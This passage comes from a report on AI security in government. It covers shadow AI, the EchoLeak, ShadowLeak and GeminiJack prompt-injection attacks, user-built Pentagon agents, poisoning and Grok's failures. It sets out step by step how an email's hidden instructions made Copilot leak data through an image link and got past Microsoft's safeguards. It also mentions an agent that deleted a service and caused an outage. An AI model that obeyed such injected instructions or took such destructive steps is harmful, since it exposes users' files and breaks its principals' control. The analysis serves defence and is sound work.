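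Even the result on shadow AI depends on how one counts. The paper says that shadow AI routinely breaks data sovereignty rules, and it gives ISO 27001 full marks on data sovereignty. A framework that restricts where data may go therefore partly addresses shadow AI without mentioning it. Some of the ratings also look careless. The paper gives the AI RMF full marks for explainability because of its "Explain function", but the paper's own description of the framework lists only four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

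The study is conceptual, as its authors acknowledge. They built the typology from existing literature and their own judgement, without interviews, case studies or a formal coding process, and have not tested it in any public body. The typology is useful as a checklist, but it cannot show how often each cause leads to a failure or whether closing a gap in a framework would prevent one.

The CISA case is a poor match for it. CISA had a block, a procedure for exceptions and software that raised alerts, and DHS officials had a duty to investigate. If the hostile official's account is right, the weak point was that the agency's most senior person could press his own staff for an exception, which none of the ten causes describes.

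### Blocking public tools or supplying approved ones

Blocking an AI site on office computers prevents employees from uploading files to it from those computers. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that DHS went further in October 2026 and ordered those agencies to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, citing the transfer of data to servers in China and possible malware. The order is too recent to show any effect. The CISA case is modest evidence in favour of blocking, since the reported leak came through an exception to the block. But employees can still use a blocked site on their own phones, and blocking may push them to do so, where the employer cannot see it.

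Agencies can instead give staff a tool that keeps data under the agency's control. DHS has configured its own chatbot, DHSChat, to stop data leaving federal systems, according to Lacsina's *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*. The Defense Department has GenAI.mil. An approved tool removes one motive for shadow AI only if staff find it good enough. Grassley asked Gottumukkala why he needed the public version of ChatGPT, and the answer would help show whether DHS's own tools were adequate.

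Approved systems can also expose sensitive files. FedScoop's *GSA exposed sensitive information to all agency users on Google Drive* describes an October 2026 report by the inspector general of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's property and purchasing. In a limited search of the agency's approved file store, the auditors found 116 sensitive files that every GSA user and contractor could open. Some contained Social Security numbers, and more than half contained physical security information. GSA had spent $7.8 million on software to detect such exposures, but the software missed these. About a third of the files were marked with some version of "for official use only", as the CISA papers were.

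GSA said that nobody outside the agency had gained access to the files. The main advantage of an approved system is that a mistake inside it is easier to contain than an upload to an outside company. Google Drive is a file store, not an AI tool, but the incident is relevant to AI because an assistant that searches a badly organised store can show employees sensitive files they would never have found by browsing.

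None of these cases compares leaks before and after an agency changed its policy, so they cannot show which approach prevents more harm. They do suggest that an agency needs both a block on public tools and a decent substitute, because a block alone encourages staff to evade it, and staff can still easily reach the public tool if it isn't blocked. Exceptions to the block need to limit which data can be entered as well as who can use the tool. CISA could have let its director try ChatGPT with published documents only, in a business workspace with training switched off, and used software to stop any file with a restricted marking from leaving the network.

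## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in an email to an office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Outlook, Word and Teams. An attacker could have used it to obtain an organisation's files just by sending an employee an email. Unlike the CISA case, in which an official uploaded the papers, the attack required no mistake by staff.

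EchoLeak, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, was attacked through indirect prompt injection. It therefore counts as an attacker-steered failure, although only the researchers who discovered it are known to have carried out the attack. Ravia (2025) describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, written for Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security. Aim sold protection against such attacks and had a reason to make the flaw sound alarming, but Microsoft confirmed it and rated it critical. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a later paper from George Washington University, analysed the attack from public information without reproducing it.

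### From an outside email to a leak

Like the benefits office's assistant, Copilot relies on retrieval. When an employee asks a question, Copilot's software searches that person's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then gives the model whatever seems relevant. Only people inside the organisation can ask Copilot questions, but anyone with an employee's email address can send a message that Copilot may retrieve.

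Suppose the benefits office used Copilot, and a stranger sent a caseworker a long, dull email that looked like office guidance. She ignores it. A week later she asks Copilot a question about a claimant's housing support, and the attack runs as follows:

1. Copilot's search finds a passage in the stranger's email that resembles her question. The software puts the passage into the prompt, next to the claimant's file.
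2. The model treats sentences in the email as instructions.
3. Following those instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into a web address in its answer.
4. The caseworker's browser contacts that address to load what appears to be a picture. The stranger's server records the request, including the sensitive information.

The first step involves some luck, because Copilot will retrieve an email about one subject only when somebody asks about that subject. Ravia's team improved the odds by writing one long email with sections on many ordinary workplace topics. Retrieval usually works passage by passage, so each section had its own chance of matching a question. The researchers did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in their demonstration it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so it is unclear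 how often the attack would have worked against a typical employee.

The researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked only if she used Copilot and its search picked up the email, but these conditions offer little protection in an office where people use the assistant every day.

According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the earlier conversation, the documents the search had retrieved, and details such as the employee's name. The input contains only some of the files the employee can open, but each question she asks adds new documents to it.

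Ravia calls the third step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes a language model use trusted data without the user's consent. The stranger has no right to see any claimant's file, but the caseworker does, and Copilot follows the stranger's instructions using her access rights.

Because of this last step, even a read-only assistant can leak data. Copilot could not send an email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral point out, but it could write an answer, and the software displaying the answer could contact the internet. The benefits office lets its assistant write only to a drafts folder, but that restriction would not stop an attack like EchoLeak if the drafts window loads pictures from outside websites.

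### The safeguards that failed

Microsoft had safeguards against most steps of the attack. The table shows how the researchers got past each safeguard.

| Link in the chain | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outside email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Private data enters the answer | Copilot uses only what the employee may open | The model did not keep an outsider's text apart from internal files |
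| The answer contains an outside link | A filter that removes such links | The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one |
| The browser contacts an outside server | A rule that allows pictures only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other web addresses on request |
| The employee checks the sources | Copilot's references to the documents it used | The email included a request never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons |

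Ravia's team easily got past the classifier by addressing its instructions to the email's recipient. An email that asks an employee to gather confidential files might be genuine, so a classifier has to determine whether the request is meant for a person or for a model, which may not be clear from the wording. Ravia adds that good collections of real injection attempts, which developers need to train a classifier, are scarce.

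The rule about approved sites took more work to get around. The researchers searched Microsoft's own services and first found a route through SharePoint, its software for internal websites, but the employee had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site for it to work. They later found a route through Teams that required no action from her.

The classifier is also harder to fix than the other safeguards. Once a programmer corrects the link filter or restricts the Teams service, that gap stays closed however the next attacker words the email. Training the classifier on the EchoLeak email would still leave attackers many other phrasings to try.

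Reddy and Gujral also rate eight possible defences against each part of the attack. These ratings are best read as informed guesses. Below the table, they attribute the results to "our tests", but they state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments.

### What Microsoft fixed and whether anyone lost data

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May, and Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. According to the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft had "fully mitigated" the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so fixing it there protected all customers.

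Customers were just as dependent on Microsoft before the repair. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Organisations that used Copilot were exposed to the flaw for about four months after Microsoft learned of it, and they could not have known unless someone told them.

The details of the repair are less clear than its date. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began to strip embedded pictures and the overlooked link format from outside content, and that Microsoft "reportedly" added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

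According to Ravia, Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. In its advisory, Microsoft stated only that nobody had exploited the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's position as "no known exploitation against customers", which is the most cautious version and the safest. Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks because, in the attack's final form, the stolen data passed through its Teams service, but the public accounts do not explain how it searched for them. A victim would have noticed very little, since the leak looked like a picture that had failed to load.

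### Copilot in public bodies

Britain's National Health Service is one of the largest public users of Copilot. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rollout followed a trial with 30,000 people, who were said to have saved 43 minutes a day. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak a year before the rollout, so the flaw could not have affected people who first received Copilot through it.

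Health workers receive email from patients, suppliers and strangers, and they hold some of the most private records a government keeps. Sherwood Forest Hospitals, an NHS trust in the English Midlands, has a staff guide that covers using Copilot securely with confidential matters. Such advice can prevent careless uploads like those at CISA, but it would not have helped against EchoLeak if Ravia is right that no user behaviour could have stopped the attack.

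Microsoft also runs separate cloud editions for some governments. Neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral say whether EchoLeak affected those editions. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as confined to a service that Microsoft hosts, but this does not show whether the government editions were affected, because Microsoft hosts them too.

Ravia's disclosure reproduces the list of sites from which Copilot's page could load pictures. One address on the list ends in ic.gov, the internet domain of the US intelligence agencies, so Microsoft may have used a single list for several editions. This does not show that any government edition ran a vulnerable version of Copilot, or that the Teams service behaved the same way in those editions.

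### A class of flaws

EchoLeak had close predecessors, although Ravia presents it as the first practical attack of its kind. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one against the same product, which a researcher reported to Microsoft in February 2024. Instructions in an email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The attacker received the data only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

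The programmer Simon Willison had seen similar attacks in a dozen products. In a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, he calls EchoLeak an extended variant of them and blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads outside email and searches internal files already has the first two. EchoLeak removed the need for a click, which had been the victim's last chance to avoid the leak.

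Other companies' assistants had the same weakness. An attack called ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long research tasks, when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed Deep Research to find private data in the inbox, put it in a web address and visit that address. Here the request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that an employer monitoring its own computers and networks might therefore have missed it.

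GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, is the closest parallel to EchoLeak. The security firm Noma found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker put instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* says the attack ran automatically when an employee made a routine search, and could have stolen emails, calendars and documents.

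Noma called GeminiJack "an architectural weakness", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. The description is fair because the search worked as intended, finding relevant documents and passing them to the model, and the risk arose because outsiders could write some of those documents. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that the flaw affected millions of users, but that figure can only describe people who were exposed to it. SecurityWeek reports only that attackers could have exploited the flaw.

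### The comparison with SQL injection

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The centre's David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to expect that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way.

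Unlike a database, a language model cannot keep an outsider's text separate from its instructions. Developers can put labels around an outside email and train the model to ignore any instructions between them, and David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But the labels are also text in the same sequence. Blocking known phrases is an even weaker defence, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

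David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that has special powers and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Copilot fits this description because it used the employee's access to internal files on behalf of a stranger. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises organisations not to use a model where they cannot accept the risk that remains after they have limited what it can do.

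He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot would have lost access to internal files on reading the stranger's email. But an assistant for a benefits office must read a claimant's email and case file together. The rule could allow that if the claimant is entitled to see her own file, but it would not allow the office's present arrangement, in which the model can read one claimant's email while it has access to 40,000 files.

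David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had put databases behind many websites without protecting them, and that it took a decade of breaches to establish better habits. He fears a similar wave of attacks as companies add generative AI to most of their software. Developers had a complete technical fix for SQL injection and were slow to use it, but nobody has one for prompt injection.

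### Closing one chain at a time

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google can reasonably reply that they can stop a given attack without solving prompt injection. EchoLeak needed every one of its steps to work, so blocking any one of them would have stopped it. For example, a model might follow an attacker's instructions and still leak nothing if its answer had no way to reach the attacker.

Some repairs block more than one attack. *Trust No AI* reports that after researchers found a leak through links in Amazon Q for Business, an office assistant, Amazon stopped the product from displaying links at all. That made the product a little less useful, but it prevented any email from exploiting links in this way. The four best-documented attacks also all led to repairs, and none has a known victim.

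| Attack | Product | What the user had to do | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a hidden-data link | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click the link | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Run a task with email connected | June 2025 | August 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Gemini Enterprise, Vertex AI Search | Run a search | June 2025 | By December 2025 |

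These repairs depended on researchers who found the flaws first and reported them privately. Even then, the products stayed vulnerable for two to about six months. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service that found such a flaw would not report it, and its attacks would be hard to notice.

New flaws have also kept appearing. After Google stopped Gemini from displaying pictures and links in the ways that made data theft easy, researchers at Tenable, a security company, found another way to get data out. Microsoft has disclosed further flaws in Copilot. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records one from October 2025, and Microsoft announced another in June 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Much like the description of EchoLeak, the short public descriptions of both flaws mention "command injection" that could disclose information to an outsider. They do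 not explain how the attacks worked.

Two news reports published a day apart in June 2026 probably concern the same Copilot flaw. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, says it would allow data theft with one click. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports that it exposed company files and login codes. Security researchers found the flaw, although Okemwa's headline refers to attackers. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was already among the approved sites in Ravia's disclosure a year earlier, but that alone does not show that the two attacks used the same route.

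SearchLeak required a click and EchoLeak did not, which may mean that Microsoft's repairs have made theft harder, though one example is weak evidence. The growing list of flaws does not prove that Copilot is becoming less safe either, since more researchers are now looking for them. But this reasoning applies only to attacks that somebody has found. A public body that chooses such an assistant must also plan for unreported attacks, and it cannot fix the flaws itself.

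### The confidential label that Copilot ignored

In early 2026, Copilot mishandled confidential emails even though no attacker was involved. Organisations can attach a label such as "Confidential" to an email or document and set a rule that Copilot must not process anything with that label. For several weeks, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

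Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and on 3 February Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in notice CW1226324. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The site's writer then tested the rule with a labelled message about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents, which is how the rule should work, but the reply still revealed that a confidential message about the project existed.

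The author found it odd that Microsoft had missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious folder to test. He also wondered whether the error had always been there or a later change had introduced it. If it had always been there, the rule had failed for much longer than the three weeks between the first reports and the repair.

The notice also appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, relays a BBC report in which the NHS said that only the people who wrote the processed drafts and sent messages could see them, and that the fault had not exposed patient data. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably included earlier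 emails in the thread, so Copilot may have summarised other people's words too.

If those statements are right, this failure was much less severe than EchoLeak could have been. An employee saw a summary of her own correspondence, and no outsider received anything. But the AI system processed emails that the organisation had decided to keep out of it. Employees had no particular reason to notice, because a summary of a confidential email looks like any other summary.

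The repairs also differ. The label rule is ordinary software that either excludes an email or does not, so Microsoft could correct the code and customers could check the fix with a test message. A model that resists one test message may still fail against a real attack, because attackers will word theirs differently.

The two kinds of failure can still make each other worse. A working label rule keeps the most sensitive emails out of the model's input, where injected instructions could reach them. While the rule was broken, an attack like EchoLeak could have drawn on labelled emails as well. By design, the rule also left some labelled files uncovered. Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that from mid-April 2026 the rule would cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever an organisation stored them.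 Until then, Copilot could process some correctly labelled files even with the rule switched on, depending on where they were saved.

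## GenAI.mil: many user-built agents and several model suppliers on one platform

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's internal platform for commercial generative AI. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform now has models from three companies, whereas Copilot customers depend on one company for one assistant. GenAI.mil users have also built more than 100,000 agents.

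No public report describes a breach of GenAI.mil. The Pentagon might not announce one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the platform is secure. Outsiders have to judge its risks from how it works and from failures in other systems.

### Users, agents and models

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He said only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration.

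The 1.7 million figure is probably out of date. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, had already given it in the summer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total.

Most of the work is administrative. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) describes the department's own showcase example, in which nine writers in an Army corps used GenAI.mil to produce the orders for an exercise in six weeks. That job usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Officials do not intend to use the platform's models in combat, but Mazol said the department would also put such models on its secret and top-secret networks, where a leak could do far more damage.

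Users began building agents in March 2026, when Google added Agent Designer, a tool that builds an agent from a description of a task in ordinary language. By mid-April, users had built 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is an average of about 11 runs per agent, but a popular agent may be run thousands of times a week, so most agents were probably run only a few times.

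*How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later Defense One page that Google sponsored, puts the total at more than half a million. Google has an interest in a high number, and the department's own public figure is still "more than 100,000".

Many of these agents are also less powerful than the name suggests. Among the most popular are ones that draft a report on lessons learned or an estimate of what an operation requires, which a person is supposed to review. On NASCIO's scale, these are closer to assistants than to software that manages a case by itself. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* does promise more: agents that carry out tasks in several steps, draw on various data sources and go to whole teams "for immediate deployment". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, although only Congress can change its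 legal name.)

On 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil added two models alongside Gemini. They are OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government from Starshield AI, which supplies xAI's Grok model to the department. ChatGPT Mil has its own tool for building custom assistants, which gives users a second way to make them.

### What the platform's accreditation covers

All three models are cleared at Impact Level 5 (IL5) for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government information that is not secret but still needs protection. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes IL5 as the highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data.

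IL5 is mainly a standard for the computing environment, covering things such as who can log in, how the supplier encrypts and separates data, and how it monitors its systems. These controls address the main problem in the CISA case. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its public models.

But a secure environment can host a model that gives false answers or follows instructions hidden in a document, or an agent with far more access than its task requires. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the IL5 authorisation shows the system "meets rigorous security controls" and that it sets clear boundaries for agents. This may be true of the platform, but an authorisation granted before a user builds an agent cannot include a check of that agent. Users built about 3,000 agents a day in the first five weeks, too many for specialists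 to examine one by one.

A former defence official said that models must also undergo security tests involving the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency before they can join GenAI.mil. Robert Malpass, a deputy to the chief digital and AI officer, praised a team that was working on "how to evaluate the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work that uses AI. His wording suggests that the methods were still being developed while the agents were already in use. The public accounts do not cover whether any of these tests include prompt injection or poisoned data.

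The approval process may come to rely on AI. Edwards reports that the department is trying out agents to automate parts of it, and that Stanley thinks generative AI could take over much of the paperwork. This could free specialists to do more testing, or it could allow paperwork to be completed for systems that nobody has examined closely.

IL5 also does not determine what staff may enter. The Navy, which required its commands to move to GenAI.mil by April 2026, forbids personal data and protected health information on the platform. But *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of Agent Designer, lists employee award submissions among the documents that agents can help draft, and it is difficult to nominate someone for an award without giving personal details. If the ban depends on users remembering it, some will break it by accident, and an agent built to draft award submissions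 will repeat the mistake each time it runs.

### Agents with inherited permissions

The person who builds an agent decides what it can read, and usually has no security training. Suppose a supply clerk makes an agent that answers questions about spare parts. She uploads three spreadsheets, one of which has a forgotten tab listing the vehicles that are out of action, and shares the agent with 200 colleagues. Any of them could then find out which vehicles are out of action by asking the agent, even though none of them can open the spreadsheet.

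In Google's commercial version of the software, people who use a shared agent can ask about the contents of its uploaded files even if they have no access to the files themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*. An owner can share an agent with up to 1,500 individual accounts and, if an administrator allows it, with groups.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about connectors, which are live links from an agent to a mailbox or file store. *Share a chat agent* says that users can still reach only the data they have permission to see. But another version of the page, Google Cloud's *Share an agent*, says that sharing an agent also shares access to all its data sources. The second rule would be much more dangerous, because one careless builder could open a whole file store to a team. The Pentagon's public notices don't specify which rule applies on GenAI.mil.

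Even under the stricter rule, an agent that also reads text from outsiders could be open to an attack like EchoLeak.

CISA (2026) and partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026. The risks they name include privilege escalation, in which a person or program gains more access than it was given, and gaps in accountability. The clerk's agent has both problems. It gives her colleagues access that nobody decided to give them, and it may keep running with no one responsible for it after she moves to another post.

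Staff cuts may make this worse. Glassman, a Pentagon official, linked the demand for AI to the loss of "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme (DefenseScoop, 2026). If agents replace the colleagues who used to check a draft, catching errors depends more on the person who asked for it.

Sceptics quoted by Breaking Defense point to failures outside government. In the most serious, an Amazon coding agent reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent that only drafts reports could not do this, but similar failures could occur if the department connects agents to software that can change records, order parts or run code. The tool that lets a clerk draft a memo would then also let her automate actions that take effect immediately.

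Pentagon officials answer that moving slowly is also dangerous. Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy in Stanley's office, described AI as a race with adversaries and said the military could not spend five to ten years on each new tool. Letting staff build agents on GenAI.mil may also reduce shadow AI, and the department can at least find those agents and switch them off. Neither argument is a reason to make every agent easy to share, since the department could let anyone build an agent for personal use and inspect only the few that reach hundreds of people. By September 2026, Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to agents.

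### Answers more sensitive than any source document

An assistant can reveal a secret that none of its documents contains. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in Broadcom's security business, gave an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment reports and deployment plans. When someone asks which units are likely to have trouble over the next 60 days, the system combines these sources into an assessment of the force's weak points.

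For example, a fictional battalion has 40 trucks. A maintenance list shows that 12 of them need new gearboxes, a supply record shows that the gearboxes will arrive in 70 days, and a planning document shows that the battalion leaves in 50 days. Each fact is not very sensitive by itself, but together they show that the battalion will deploy with 28 working trucks, which would be valuable information to an enemy.

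Ordinary access controls do not catch this, because they check whether a user may open each document, and in this example the user may open all three. The answer then goes into a memo with the same marking as its sources, or none, and onto a network not meant for classified information. Under American classification rules, a collection of unclassified facts can be classified if the combination reveals something new. But a person has to notice, and someone who gets the finished answer from an assistant may never see how many sources it drew on.

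Analysts have always been able to put such facts together, but they needed time and had to know where to look. Those obstacles protected information that nobody had formally classified. An assistant removes much of that protection, because any user, or anyone who steals a user's password, can ask it to find and combine the facts.

The Pentagon also wants staff to combine more data. Mapes said at a conference in October 2026 that "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). His office's data programme already covers 800 sources, and GenAI.mil is meant to help users find insights in data stores they could not search effectively before. Combining data is both the platform's main benefit and the cause of the risk, so restricting it too tightly would defeat the purpose.

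Lee's example is hypothetical, and his company sells products for protecting data. No public case shows GenAI.mil producing a secret this way. The answers could also be wrong, since a model may combine records about different units or miss that a part has already arrived. A commander might then act on a weakness that does not exist.

### Poisoned documents and training data

An attacker could poison GenAI.mil much more easily by tampering with the documents that agents search than by tampering with a supplier's training data.

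Suppose a maintenance unit keeps its manuals in a shared folder, and an agent uses them to answer mechanics' questions. Someone with access to the folder deliberately changes an inspection interval from 90 days to 180. The agent now gives the wrong interval to every mechanic who asks. It cites the official folder, so a mechanic who checks the source finds the same wrong interval. A filter for prompt injection would not catch the change, because the altered page contains no instructions to the model. A typing error would have the same effect, and investigators could distinguish it from a deliberate change only with a record of who edited the page.

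The best protection is to limit who can write to the store. The Army's recruiting chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from selected, approved guidance. This makes poisoning harder, though a chatbot can still misstate approved pages, as MyCity did. User-built agents are harder to protect because each builder chooses the documents and may use a folder that hundreds of people can edit.

Attackers could also influence Gemini's answers on GenAI.mil through the public web. By default, Gemini checks its answers against stored copies of Google search results to reduce false statements. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry this could corrupt the results. Their concern is reasonable, because anyone can publish a web page, and a hostile government could publish many that agree with each other. Search rankings give some protection on popular subjects,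 but much less on equipment that few pages describe.

Poisoning a model's training data is harder. An attacker has to publish material that the supplier collects, and enough of it has to survive filtering to affect the model. The attacker might be trying to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Testers who do not know the trigger could therefore ask the model thousands of questions without seeing anything wrong.

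The Pentagon buys its models already trained and depends on the suppliers to keep poisoned material out of the training data. OpenAI has promised not to train public models on the department's data. This prevents that data from leaking through training but doesn't protect against poisoned material already in the model. Having several suppliers helps a little, because a user can put an important question to a second model. This works less well if both models were trained on the same poisoned pages.

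### Grok and the speed of supplier changes

Suppliers can also change how a system behaves without modifying the model. Such changes caused two public failures in 2025 in Grok's answers to users on the social network X.

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt early that morning without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and tighten its checks on changes.

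Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not the underlying model. It said the update made Grok follow obsolete instructions, which led it to imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. According to xAI, the faulty code was active for 16 hours.

The May failure resembles one steered by an attacker because, by xAI's account, someone without authority directed what the system did, although that person was apparently an insider. The July failure was a mistake. Tests of the model alone would have missed both failures because the fault was in its instructions. Both were easy to notice because Grok was posting in public. If a similar change made a staff assistant slant its summaries slightly, each user would see only a few drafts and might never suspect a common cause.

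These failures show how quickly a supplier's error can reach every user. xAI's controls also failed again soon after the company promised to improve them. Grok for Government would not necessarily behave the same way, because the faults were in the bot on X and a government version can run on different instructions.

The Pentagon still adopted Grok after these failures. It gave xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contracts worth up to $800 million in total, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. According to BGR, xAI was then facing a backlash because Grok had generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Grok joined the platform more than seven months after the announcement.

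GAO investigators have since developed detailed plans for attacks with the help of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, despite the products' safeguards, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). All three of GenAI.mil's model families were on that list, so replacing one supplier with another would not have avoided the weakness. The result concerns deliberate misuse, so it is a poor guide to how often the same models would mislead a clerk who asks an ordinary question.

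A supplier can also change what an approved product does by adding a feature. MeriTalk reports a case described by Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, in which human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. The addition changed what could happen to the records, although the app kept the same name. A public body that approves a product only once needs a way to learn of such changes, whether through its contract or by controlling which version it runs.

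### The case for several suppliers

Pentagon officials say they want several suppliers to prevent "vendor lock", in which a customer depends so heavily on one company that leaving becomes too costly. Users can also choose the model that suits the task. One official suggested Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-heavy work. If one model fails or its supplier withdraws it, staff can switch to another.

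Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, until the end of August 2026, although OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had announced in February that ChatGPT would be added. A serious fault in Gemini during that time would have affected every user at once.

More suppliers also mean more companies whose updates, staff and training data the department has to trust. Users can switch chatbots more easily than agents. They can paste a question into a different model in seconds, but someone who has built an agent in Google's tool would probably have to rebuild and retest it in OpenAI's. Each agent that staff build with Google's tool therefore makes Google harder to replace, even though the platform offers other models. One defence official had already called GenAI.mil "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into", meaning products that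 do not work together.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join GenAI.mil as well. Vincent reports that the company insisted on contract terms barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to put any AI it bought to all lawful uses. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic challenged both designations in court and had one overturned.

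| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The designation broke the statute and punished Anthropic for its public criticism | A supplier's restrictions can be a supply chain risk even without any bad motive |
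| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, though Anthropic has challenged the ruling |

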